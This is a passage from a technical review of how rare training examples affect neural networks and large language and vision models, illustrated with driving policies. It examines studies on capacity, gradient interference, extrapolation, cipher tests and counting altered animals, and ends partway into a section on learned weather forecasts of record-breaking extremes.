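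Selecting cases by outcome doesn't explain every shortfall, however. A model that underpredicts, giving only 0.6 times the signal, will average 2.4 on cases where the outcome is 5. Selection accounts for 1 of the missing 2.6, and underprediction accounts for the other 1.6. Sorting cases by prediction separates the two effects, because outcomes average 5 when this model predicts 3, while for an ideal model they would average 3. Sorting by something visible beforehand, such as the gap to the car ahead, also avoids the selection effect.

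### Which of these are defects

Errors due to a shortage of examples are real errors, in that the same learner would do better with more data under the same loss. They may still be the best anyone could do with the data at hand, as with the 11.3% in Feldman's smaller group. A model has an ordinary engineering defect if it makes more errors than the data make unavoidable, because it is too small or because regularisation stopped it from fitting its singletons. So does a network that falls back on a nearly constant output for unfamiliar inputs, if it had enough information to do better.

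The frequency prior, the conditional mean and shrinkage are optimal under the losses that produce them, so a model without them would have a higher average loss. They become defects when the model's frequencies differ from those on the road, when its probabilities are inaccurate, or when it fails to distinguish scenes that its sensors could tell apart. Outcome selection is the analyst's mistake, and retraining the model to correct it would make the model worse.

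A model that is optimal under the wrong loss can still kill somebody, so it matters where the harm from different errors is taken into account. Azhir and colleagues want to include it in the training loss, with weights for factors like mortality risk and a minimum level of performance on common cases. They concede that no algorithm can choose the weights, and propose that panels of clinicians, patients and others set them openly, which has the real advantage of making the value judgement visible. But weights in the training loss have little effect on a model that already fits its training data, as a large driving policy may well do. Weighting the predicted probabilities by harm when the planner chooses a path avoids this problem, but it depends on the probabilities being right.

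In the burning-vehicle case, an engineer can check how much probability the policy assigned to fire. If it assigned almost none despite a clear view and drove past, it has probably not learned what fires look like, and more recordings should help. If it assigned a well-founded 5% and still drove past, more recordings of the same kind might not change its behaviour, because the fault is in how the planner uses that probability.

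## Controlled training experiments on frequency

The most direct way to learn how rarity affects a model is to train it several times, changing only how often a case appears. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial driving policy, but researchers have done it with small networks, simulated collisions and language models of up to 4 billion parameters. These experiments let researchers set both the network's size and the number of examples, whereas in a finished policy it is hard to tell which of the two was too small when the policy makes a mistake.

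### Which features a small model keeps

A model that is too small to fit everything must leave something out. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, work out what that is for a simple network that solves several tasks at once. The network compresses each input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width, and computes every answer from those numbers. Each task has its own features, meaning directions in the input that affect the answer. A feature's strength is the error it adds to its task if the network ignores it. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, ignoring that feature adds

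$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

to the average loss. The best network of width $N$ therefore keeps the $N$ features with the largest values of $u$, however much data it gets.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplied by frequency, the common task's first five features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's first two have values of 0.05 and 0.0125. Four common features rank above the rare task's first feature, so a model needs a width of at least 5 to include it.

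| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Error left on common task | Error left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 5% | 17% |

The two tasks are equally difficult, so the gap in each row comes entirely from their frequencies. Feldman's smaller group did worse because it had fewer examples. Here the data is unlimited, and the rare task still does worse because the network lacks the capacity for it. If the rare task's share were 0.03%, like that of unusual scenes in Waymo's logs, the network would learn its first feature only at width 58. If a developer raised the share to 50%, the network would learn features from the two tasks alternately as its width increased. Huang and colleagues note that showing a task more often may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

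Huang and colleagues tested the ranking on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and the errors on each task closely matched the prediction. When they extended training from 100,000 to 1 million steps at six widths, the tasks that didn't fit stayed near the error of guessing the average, so the narrow networks did not just need more time. When they also varied how many features a task needed, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, because a strong feature of a rare task can matter more than a weak feature of a common one.

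The simple network leaves out two things that matter for driving. Its tasks share no features, so learning one cannot help with another, whereas learning to handle parked vans can help a driving policy handle fallen trees. The network also receives the task's identity with each input and has a separate output stage for each task, so if it lacks the capacity to learn a task, it outputs roughly that task's average answer. The experiment can therefore show larger errors on rare tasks, but it cannot show a network mistaking a rare task for a common one.

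### How common examples undo rare ones

Even a network with enough capacity for a rare task has to learn it from examples that arrive far apart in training. The many updates from common examples in between change the same parameters and may undo what the network learned from the rare example. Researchers call this gradient interference.

Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a single neuron that can point toward a common task or, at right angles to it, a rare one. Suppose the neuron points almost entirely at the common task and a rare example turns it by a small angle $\theta_0$. After $G$ updates on common examples with step size $\eta$, the remaining angle is about

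$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With a step size of 0.01 and 100 common updates, about 13% of the turn is left when the next rare example arrives.

A wider network has less of this problem because common examples stop producing large updates once it has learned them. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the common tasks' gradient is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \delta}$, where $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet captured and $\lambda_1$ is the weight of their strongest feature. As $\delta$ approaches zero, so does the common tasks' gradient, and the network keeps what it has learned about the rare task.

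One experiment tested this by keeping the rare task's overall frequency fixed while changing its spacing. It withheld the task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then delivered all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

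The spacing result suggests that showing rare cases more often may work better than giving them more weight. If one in a million training examples showed a burning vehicle and each batch held a thousand examples, a burning vehicle would appear about once every thousand batches. Giving that example a thousand times the weight would make its update larger but wouldn't shorten the gap, whereas showing it in every batch would close the gap. This is an inference from the test by Huang and colleagues, who didn't compare the two remedies directly.

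### The same test in language models

The more realistic test used OLMo, an open system for training language models. Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, and inserted examples of an invented task at frequencies they controlled. They gave each of 100 random words a secret number from 0 to 99. Each example was three words, such as "address analyze pony", and the third word showed whether the first word's number was smaller than the second's. A second invented task used addition that wraps around at 100.

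Because the tasks were new, the researchers knew how often each one had appeared in training, which is very hard to establish for a natural skill. They held back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model couldn't do well on the test by memorizing the training examples. Task frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the invented tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could, and they also got the held-out examples right. With ten or more comparison examples per batch, models of any size that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were about equally good at the comparison task, though larger models improved faster. At one example per batch, this relationship broke down for the smaller models one after another, and they levelled out at a higher error. Spacing mattered here too, as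 delivering 100 examples once every 100 batches led to a higher error than delivering one in every batch.

The evidence for interference inside these models is weaker than the evidence on error rates. Huang and colleagues compared the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparison task, using a similarity score where 0 means unrelated. The score was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, in the 20-million-parameter model. They interpret the higher score as random collisions between the two kinds of update. But if the score is a signed average, a positive value means that updates from ordinary text moved the small model, on average, slightly in the direction that improves the task. The score's large variation between batches fits the interference account better than its average does.

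These runs are better evidence about cases that are rare as a share of the data than about cases with few examples. Even at one example every ten batches, a full run of about 50,000 batches includes about 5,000 examples of the task, whereas a fleet might have three recordings of burning vehicles. Huang and colleagues also caution that they didn't test larger models, unusually long training, or more extreme frequencies, and that they chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models do learn.

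### Exceptions that drift toward the rule

A network can also get worse on rare cases while its average performance improves. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, studied this with a curve that follows one rule almost everywhere and breaks it in one place. The study was inspired by children learning English, who may say "went", then switch to "goed", and later return to "went".

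In the main experiment, the rule is a sine wave on the interval from 0 to 1, and the targets for inputs between 0.55 and 0.70 are 0.8 higher than the rule gives. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units is trained on 256 points. Sabatelli measured the average signed difference between the network's output and the rule in the middle of the exceptional stretch, which shows the direction of the error as well as its size. A difference of 0 means the network's output follows the rule and misses the exceptions, and a difference of 0.8 means it fits them correctly.

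With 15% of the points in the exceptional stretch, the offset reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43, and then rose toward 0.8. During the fall, the error on exceptions grew several-fold while the error on ordinary points kept shrinking. Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions from 2.5% to 40%, running each setting 20 times. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the points, the offset fell by about 0.5 from its early peak, which took the predictions nearly all the way back to the rule. The drop was close to zero when the share was 40%.

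The drop also depended on the shape of the function. Three of the four functions Sabatelli tried showed it, including one in which the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. For the fourth, a cubic curve with a wave added, the drop was only 0.005.

The starting point of training may explain both results without any unlearning. In the stretch where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine wave averages about −0.70. An untrained network that outputs zero everywhere therefore has an offset of 0.70, which happens to be nearly right for the exceptions. As it learns the wave, it moves away from them. The fourth function averages about +0.48 in the same stretch, so the same network would start with an offset of −0.48 and reach the rule before the exceptions. Sabatelli reports that the error on exceptions first fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so the network learned something early on, but learning a rough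 downward slope might have been enough to produce that drop.

On either explanation, the network's outputs for rare exceptions are close to the rule for part of training, and the rarer the exceptions, the closer the outputs get. This makes the average loss a poor guide to when to stop training. If exceptions make up 2.5% of the data and the network treats them all as ordinary, each has a squared error of 0.64, but together they add only 0.016 to the average.

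All the networks eventually recovered, so the drift toward the rule was temporary. Sabatelli kept the total at 256 points, so there were about six exceptions at 2.5% and about a hundred at 40%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of exceptions being a small share of the data from the effect of there being few of them. The exceptions were also trivial to locate because each input had a single coordinate, whereas they are much harder to locate in camera images.

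### Two futures from one starting state

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* to separate the effects of share and number. They studied world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Their benchmark, TailWorld, consists of simulated collisions between a disc and a movable pillar in two dimensions, and between a ball and a cylinder in three. The objects look the same in every environment, but their bounciness and relative masses vary. The model has to infer these properties, which together form the physical rule, from a short demonstration video. It then sees half a second of a new scene, before anything has collided, and predicts the next five seconds.

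For each new scene, the simulator produces two futures from the same starting state, one under the rule in the demonstration and one under a rule that was common in training. The two futures are identical until the first collision, so only the demonstration indicates which one the model should predict. Ordinary error scores show how far a prediction is from the correct future, but not whether it has moved toward what was typical in training. Measuring its distance from the common rule's future as well separates those predictions from ones that are far from both.

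The rare rules make up 5% of the training samples in every condition, so the expected number of rare-rule samples stays the same. The common rule appears 1, 4 or 16 times as often as the rare ones, making up 5%, 20% or 80% of the samples. Other rules fill the remainder, and their share falls from 90% to 15% as the common rule becomes more common. The training data therefore also becomes less varied, which could by itself make the model worse at inferring rules.

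Xiao and colleagues also varied how much evidence the demonstration gave. The short version ends 0.6 seconds after the first collision and the long one runs for six seconds. Their own method, RIFT, shows why length should matter. It compares candidate rules by how badly each explains the demonstration, a cost written $E$, and adds an adjustable preference for frequent rules. A rare rule $\ell$ beats a frequent rule $h$ when

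$$E_h - E_\ell > \tau \ln\frac{n_h}{n_\ell}$$

where $n_h$ and $n_\ell$ count how often each rule appeared in training and $\tau$ sets the strength of the preference. This has the same form as weighing evidence against prior odds. With $\tau = 1$, the rare rule needs an advantage of 1.39 when the other is 4 times as common and 2.77 when it is 16 times as common. If each collision in the video gave the rare rule an advantage of 2, one collision would be enough at 4 to 1 but not at 16 to 1, where it would take two.

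RIFT's results agree with this. Short demonstrations reduced its errors a lot at all three ratios, and full ones kept them low throughout. With full demonstrations, RIFT's accuracy also depended less on the setting of $\tau$. Its errors were higher without a demonstration, as expected, because the opening half-second contains no information about the rule.

RIFT was also more accurate than the alternatives. Its predicted positions were off by an average of 0.09 m in two dimensions and 0.10 m in three, compared with 0.18 m in both cases for the best of five other methods trained on the same tasks. Two large pretrained video models, used without further training, were off by 0.44 to 0.69 m.

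Those averages don't show which way the errors went. Part of the evidence that an existing model follows the common rule is a plotted example, in which a method called MaNGO predicts motion closer to the common future than to the true one after the collision. One of the pretrained video models also gets this collision wrong, but Xiao and colleagues don't describe it as following the common rule. They have broader evidence that the other methods make less use of demonstrations. When they kept the starting state and swapped the demonstration, RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid case, and no other method matched it on both direction and accuracy. But a model that responds too little to a demonstration may be following the common rule, some average of all the rules, or neither. The title's claim that world models favour learned priors is plausible, but the evidence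 for it is weaker than the evidence for RIFT.

Large video models also do worse on unusual physics in tests that didn't control the training data. *TAILOR* (2026) found that their performance fell steadily from regular interactions between objects to unconventional and then impossible ones. This decline can't be attributed to frequency without knowing how often each kind of interaction appeared in training, since the unusual ones may be harder to depict. *CaliBench* (2026) found that video world models put too much probability on a few outcomes of random physical processes, which is a concern for using them to test driving policies.

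### Reverting to a constant

The experiments so far concern inputs that are rare but present in training. An older line of work looks at inputs that move away from the training data altogether. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a single constant. That constant tends to be the best prediction one could make without looking at the input,

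$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For squared error, this is the average of all training outputs. For a classifier, it is the overall frequency of each label.

The constant is a much broader average than the conditional mean. A policy that is uncertain about a ladder averages over similar scenes, while one that has reverted to the constant averages over all driving, regardless of what the scene contains.

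Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the network's weights responding less to unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, called a bias. Training tunes the weights to respond to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases make up most of the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that an input's signal collapses unless the input lies in a narrow set of directions.

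They tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The shifts included added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in other countries and product reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the tested models' outputs generally were to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

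Outputs did not always revert to the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, the signal inside the network grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. A model that estimates people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when the images were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. The noise was just as foreign to the training data as the blur, but its uneven texture possibly resembled the wrinkles that the network had learned to associate with age.

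Two details of the method weaken the evidence for rare driving scenes in particular. The measure of unfamiliarity can't separate rare inputs from out-of-distribution ones. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, a test set containing only one type of image from the training data would score as highly unfamiliar, even though the network may handle it well. A collection of night scenes with fallen trees would be such a test set. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the model had misclassified, in order to strengthen the shift. Models' predictions tend to be less confident on examples they misclassify, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

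Whether reverting to a constant output is safe depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to an image question with ten options. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. Always giving the same answer would be right one time in ten and score −3.5 on average, so declining was the best constant choice. The network declined more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images had no option to decline.

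Driving has a much less helpful constant response, because carrying on is nearly always right. Suppose carrying on earns 1 point in ordinary scenes and loses $C$ points in the 0.03% of scenes that are unusual, while stopping always earns 0. The average reward for carrying on is $0.9997 - 0.0003\,C$, so stopping is the better constant response only if $C$ exceeds about 3,300. For an imitation policy, the constant response is the average recorded path, which would take the car past the burning vehicle at an ordinary speed.

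### When networks diverge instead

Other networks instead produce increasingly extreme outputs as inputs move away from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the curve $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, then tested them beyond that range. The outcome depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

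A network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computes a function made of straight pieces. Past the last training point, the final piece continues. The curve has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, so the network follows roughly $6x - 9$ from there. At $x = 6$ that gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing. A network with sigmoid activations, which level off in both directions, settled at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, an activation common in transformers, is flat on one side, but 14 of 15 trained GELU networks kept growing in both directions because fitting this curve normally takes some units that grow to the left and some that grow to the right. At $x = 200$, one GELU network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

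Rocha and colleagues check their explanation against the function $|x|$, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner extrapolates this function almost perfectly. The failure to extrapolate therefore occurs because the network continues the wrong shape.

They think both kinds of behaviour occur, but in different settings. Classifier outputs can't diverge because probabilities have to add up to 1. Rocha and colleagues expect divergence in networks with unbounded outputs, few input dimensions and no normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a fixed range. Normalisation may matter less than this suggests, because Kang and colleagues found that signals shrank similarly in image networks with and without it. The number of input dimensions seems more important, perhaps because there are many more ways for a high-dimensional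 input not to match the patterns that the weights respond to.

A driving policy combines features of both settings. It takes in high-dimensional camera images and often a few plain numbers, such as the car's speed, and its output may be an unbounded set of positions. An unfamiliar object on the road could therefore push the policy toward an average path, while an unusually high speed could make it extend a trend too far. Rocha and colleagues argue that a constant output is in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible output raises less suspicion than an absurd one. This seems right for driving, where a checking layer like Waymo's would catch an absurd path much more easily than a plausible but wrong one.

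The paper argues more broadly that a model generalises beyond its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. That standard is too strict for driving, where a path can be a few centimetres off and still be safe. Even in the paper's own test, the GELU network stayed fairly close to the true curve just outside the training range.

### From small networks to driving policies

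A small experiment can show that a mechanism exists and what it looks like, but its figures depend on the setting. Sabatelli's work does not imply that a driving policy needs fallen trees in 40% of its data, and the width of 5 in the worked example follows from the assumed strengths. A large policy may have enough capacity for every scene in its logs, in which case the main problem would be the shortage of examples.

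Developers can find out why a policy does poorly on rare scenes, because the causes respond differently to changes in training. If capacity is the problem, a larger policy trained on the same recordings should improve on rare scenes much more than on common ones, and longer training of the small policy should not close the gap. If interference is the problem, spreading the same rare examples more evenly through training should help. If the policy has too few examples, only new and varied recordings will help much. If errors on rare scenes rise while the average loss falls, the developer may just need to train for longer.

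Developers could also copy the design of the OLMo experiment. They might add an invented road sign, with a meaning that no existing sign has, to recordings or simulated scenes. They could then train several policies, varying how often the sign appears in each one's training data, and test them all on the same scenes. Recording the typical manoeuvre for each test scene, as TailWorld does with its common future, would show whether the policies' errors tend toward that manoeuvre. Training a large policy several times would be the main expense.

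An invented sign is much simpler than most rare scenes because every instance looks alike and calls for the same response, whereas two burning vehicles may differ in almost everything a camera records. The networks in these experiments also never had to act on their own predictions, so the results can't show whether a policy that favors ordinary driving when it first sees smoke would correct the error or make it worse as it got closer.

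## Tests of large language and vision models on rare inputs

Testing a finished model takes much less compute than training several versions of it, and researchers can test far larger models than those in the controlled experiments. But it is harder to tell whether a low score on rare inputs is due to their rarity.

The obvious method is to sort test items by how often they appeared in training. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (Dudy and Bedrick, 2020) did this for next-word prediction, measuring the share of distinct words that a model predicted correctly at least once. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the share was about 50% for words that had appeared at least 1,000 times in the training text, but only 7% for words that had appeared 10 to 99 times.

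Rarity in training may explain only part of this gap. A word that is rare in the training text is usually rare in the test text too, so the model is tested on it less often. Rare words may also be harder to guess from context. For example, even a palaeontologist might not expect "velociraptor" after "The tyrannosaurus was chased by the".

### Matched pairs

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a better design, the matched pair. It tested models on two versions of a task that require the same steps, one much more common in internet text than the other. If a model does better on the common version, the reason can't be that the rare one requires more steps.

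The clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "jgnnq". To decode either, you move every letter back by the same number of places, so a shift of 2 is if anything easier than a shift of 13. But people in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2.

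The prompts always stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of sentences with a shift of 13 and 2% with a shift of 2. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used. On each of the 22 less common shifts, it scored below 3%. The other pairs showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
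|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | Invented ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Forming an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Calculating | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 33% | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | 80% | 32% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared when the two orders were similarly common, which would be surprising if GPT-4 simply found it hard to do things backwards.

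The two versions of a task could still differ in some way other than frequency. A token often contains several letters, so a language model might find the second letter of a word harder to pick out than the first. To check this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it reads as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% correctly. Reverse alphabetical order may be harder for a model because it has seldom seen the alphabet written backwards, but this is also an effect of frequency.

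### Errors that look like ordinary text

In one of the cipher examples, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the message.

To measure this bias toward likely text, McCoy and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how probable the right answer was. They took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, its accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. In many of the cipher errors, GPT-4 replaced an improbable right answer with a more probable wrong one.

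Here the frequency prior influences the answer when it should have no effect. A cipher has only one correct decoding, and reading every letter correctly gives overwhelming evidence for it. McCoy and colleagues attribute the error to the model's imperfect estimate of the evidence, which leaves several candidate answers. The model then favours the likeliest text among them. A driving policy could make the same kind of error when it encounters a burning van, even if the image clearly shows the fire.

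### A model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. On the original tasks, most of the gap between common and rare versions was gone. For example, o1 scored 100% on forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on forming them from second letters.

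When a model gets almost everything right, a test can't show which version of a task is harder for it. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. In the cipher test, o1 did about equally well with a shift of 13 and the rarer shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were ordinary, but it did better with the shift of 13 when the sentences were improbable.

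o1 also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three tasks, token use hardly differed. Extra reasoning costs little in a chat window, but a car approaching a fire has only a few seconds. A test that gives the model unlimited time could therefore miss a weakness that matters on the road.

o1 still did much better on probable text, decoding 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones. From GPT-4 to o1, the gap between common and rare tasks shrank and moved to harder cases, but it didn't close. The o1 scores come from a September 2024 preview version, so they are weak evidence about models two years newer.

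### Counting examples in the training data

Other researchers have used models whose training data is public, so that they can count relevant examples. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to factual questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, an average gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

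Two comparisons suggest that the models did badly on questions about obscure facts because they hadn't learned the facts, not because the questions were harder to understand. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, and language models from the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend when the prompt included the right paragraph.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, since the first model already did badly on them. This is fairly good evidence that training on relevant documents causes the higher accuracy. But removing the documents shrank the dataset by about 30%, and the comparison included only questions whose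 documents had been removed, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to the smaller dataset.

Larger models did better on rare facts, as the controlled experiments would predict, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolate this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They give a quadrillion parameters in their introduction, but their detailed analysis puts the size BLOOM would need to match people at more than a quintillion. Even the smaller figure is over 5,000 times BLOOM's size, too far for an extrapolation to be reliable. Adding three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt helped much more, improving accuracy on facts of every frequency, especially rare ones.

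*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) applies the same idea to images. It counts how often each concept appears in captioned image datasets and compares those counts with how well models classify, retrieve or generate images of that concept without further training. It concludes that steady improvement takes exponentially more examples. BLOOM's results on facts follow a similar curve. If driving followed such a curve, going from 10 recordings of burning vehicles to 100 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

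### Familiar animals with an extra leg

Some rare inputs are familiar except for one detail. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2% of the time, while people could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

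In 94% of the wrong answers, the models gave the usual number of legs. The full benchmark covered seven kinds of picture, including altered logos, flags and chessboards. Average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of all answers would have been correct for the familiar version of the picture.

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. Vo and colleagues reasonably take this as proof that the models knew the subjects, but it doesn't prove that they could count legs, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without looking at its legs. Only the altered pictures require counting, so the two sets are not a matched comparison.

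Objects with no usual number make a fairer comparison. Vo and colleagues tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, could tell four rectangles from five, and it was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On four-legged and five-legged animals it was right 49.7% of the time, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. So this model was poor at counting even rectangles, and it nearly always gave the usual answer when shown a familiar animal.

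The model may nevertheless have detected the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of its vision component was 95% accurate at telling four legs from five. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language component overrides the visual information. They may well be right, but every image with five legs had been edited, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of editing.

Removing the background, which weakened the cues to the familiar answer, raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

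Answers can also be biased toward a pattern that was not in any model's training data. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, with one exception, and asked models about the exceptional cell. More than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A row of parked cars might likewise cause a driving policy to misjudge the one about to pull out, even if its training data included many such cars.

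Larger models didn't do better either. In two families of open models, the larger ones gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. This is compatible with larger models being better at learning rare tasks, because they may also have learned common facts more firmly, such as that pumas have four legs.

### Newer models

Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Both models date from the summer of 2025 and are now more than a year old, so it is unclear how today's best models would do. Several newer benchmarks continue this kind of test. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs normal pictures with altered ones, such as a hand with six fingers, and *CounterCount* (2026) uses pictures like a cat with three legs. *HoloCount* (2026) changes the usual count by up to three and excludes any picture in which the true number is unclear. This exclusion matters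 because the familiar answer is a sensible guess when a picture is ambiguous.

It is also unclear whether a few examples in the prompt can correct the bias. Vo and colleagues found that showing o4-mini other animals with abnormal numbers of legs didn't help, partly because the model sometimes treated the labels as possibly wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its tests include questions about arbitrary shapes with no usual answer, which should help distinguish a bias toward familiar answers from poor counting.

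### Unknown data and unreliable counts

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers testing commercial models can only estimate how often an input appeared in it. McCoy and colleagues based their estimates on public collections of web text. In the collection they searched for ciphers, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. There are no frequency estimates for the altered animals. Pictures of five-legged pumas may be absent from the training data rather than rare in it, in which case the test measures performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

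Even with public data, the counts can be too high. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. If a question has three such documents, each with a one-in-three chance of containing the answer, there is about a 30% chance that none of them does, in which case the model may never have seen the fact. With 1,000 documents, this would almost never happen. Some failures on rare facts are therefore probably failures on facts missing from the training data, which makes the effect of rarity look larger than it is.

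Mislabelled pictures cause a similar problem. If people often give a rare bird the wrong name, the count overstates how many correct examples the model has. If the same mistake occurs in the test set, some of the model's right answers are also marked wrong. A company testing its driving policy can at least count its own recordings, but if its search software labels sunlit exhaust as smoke, the company will overestimate how many fires the policy was trained on.

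## Learned weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting avoids several problems that come up when testing commercial language models. Most leading learned weather models train on ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, so anyone can look up the hottest July afternoon in the training data for any place. Researchers can define a record before the test year begins, then compare the forecasts with what happened and with forecasts from a physics-based model, which solves equations of the atmosphere instead of learning from past cases. Driving has no equivalent model for comparison. A forecast also doesn't change the weather, so all these tests are open-loop, which makes them simpler than tests of driving.

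A record is an extreme outcome rather than a rare input. The atmosphere three days before a heat record may look ordinary, and a record July temperature for London would be unremarkable in Seville.

### Errors that grow with the margin

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against learned models. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which are learned, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European forecasting centre ECMWF. For each quarter-degree cell of the world's land, the researchers found the most extreme temperatures and wind speeds in each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond these in 2020 as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events,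 since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

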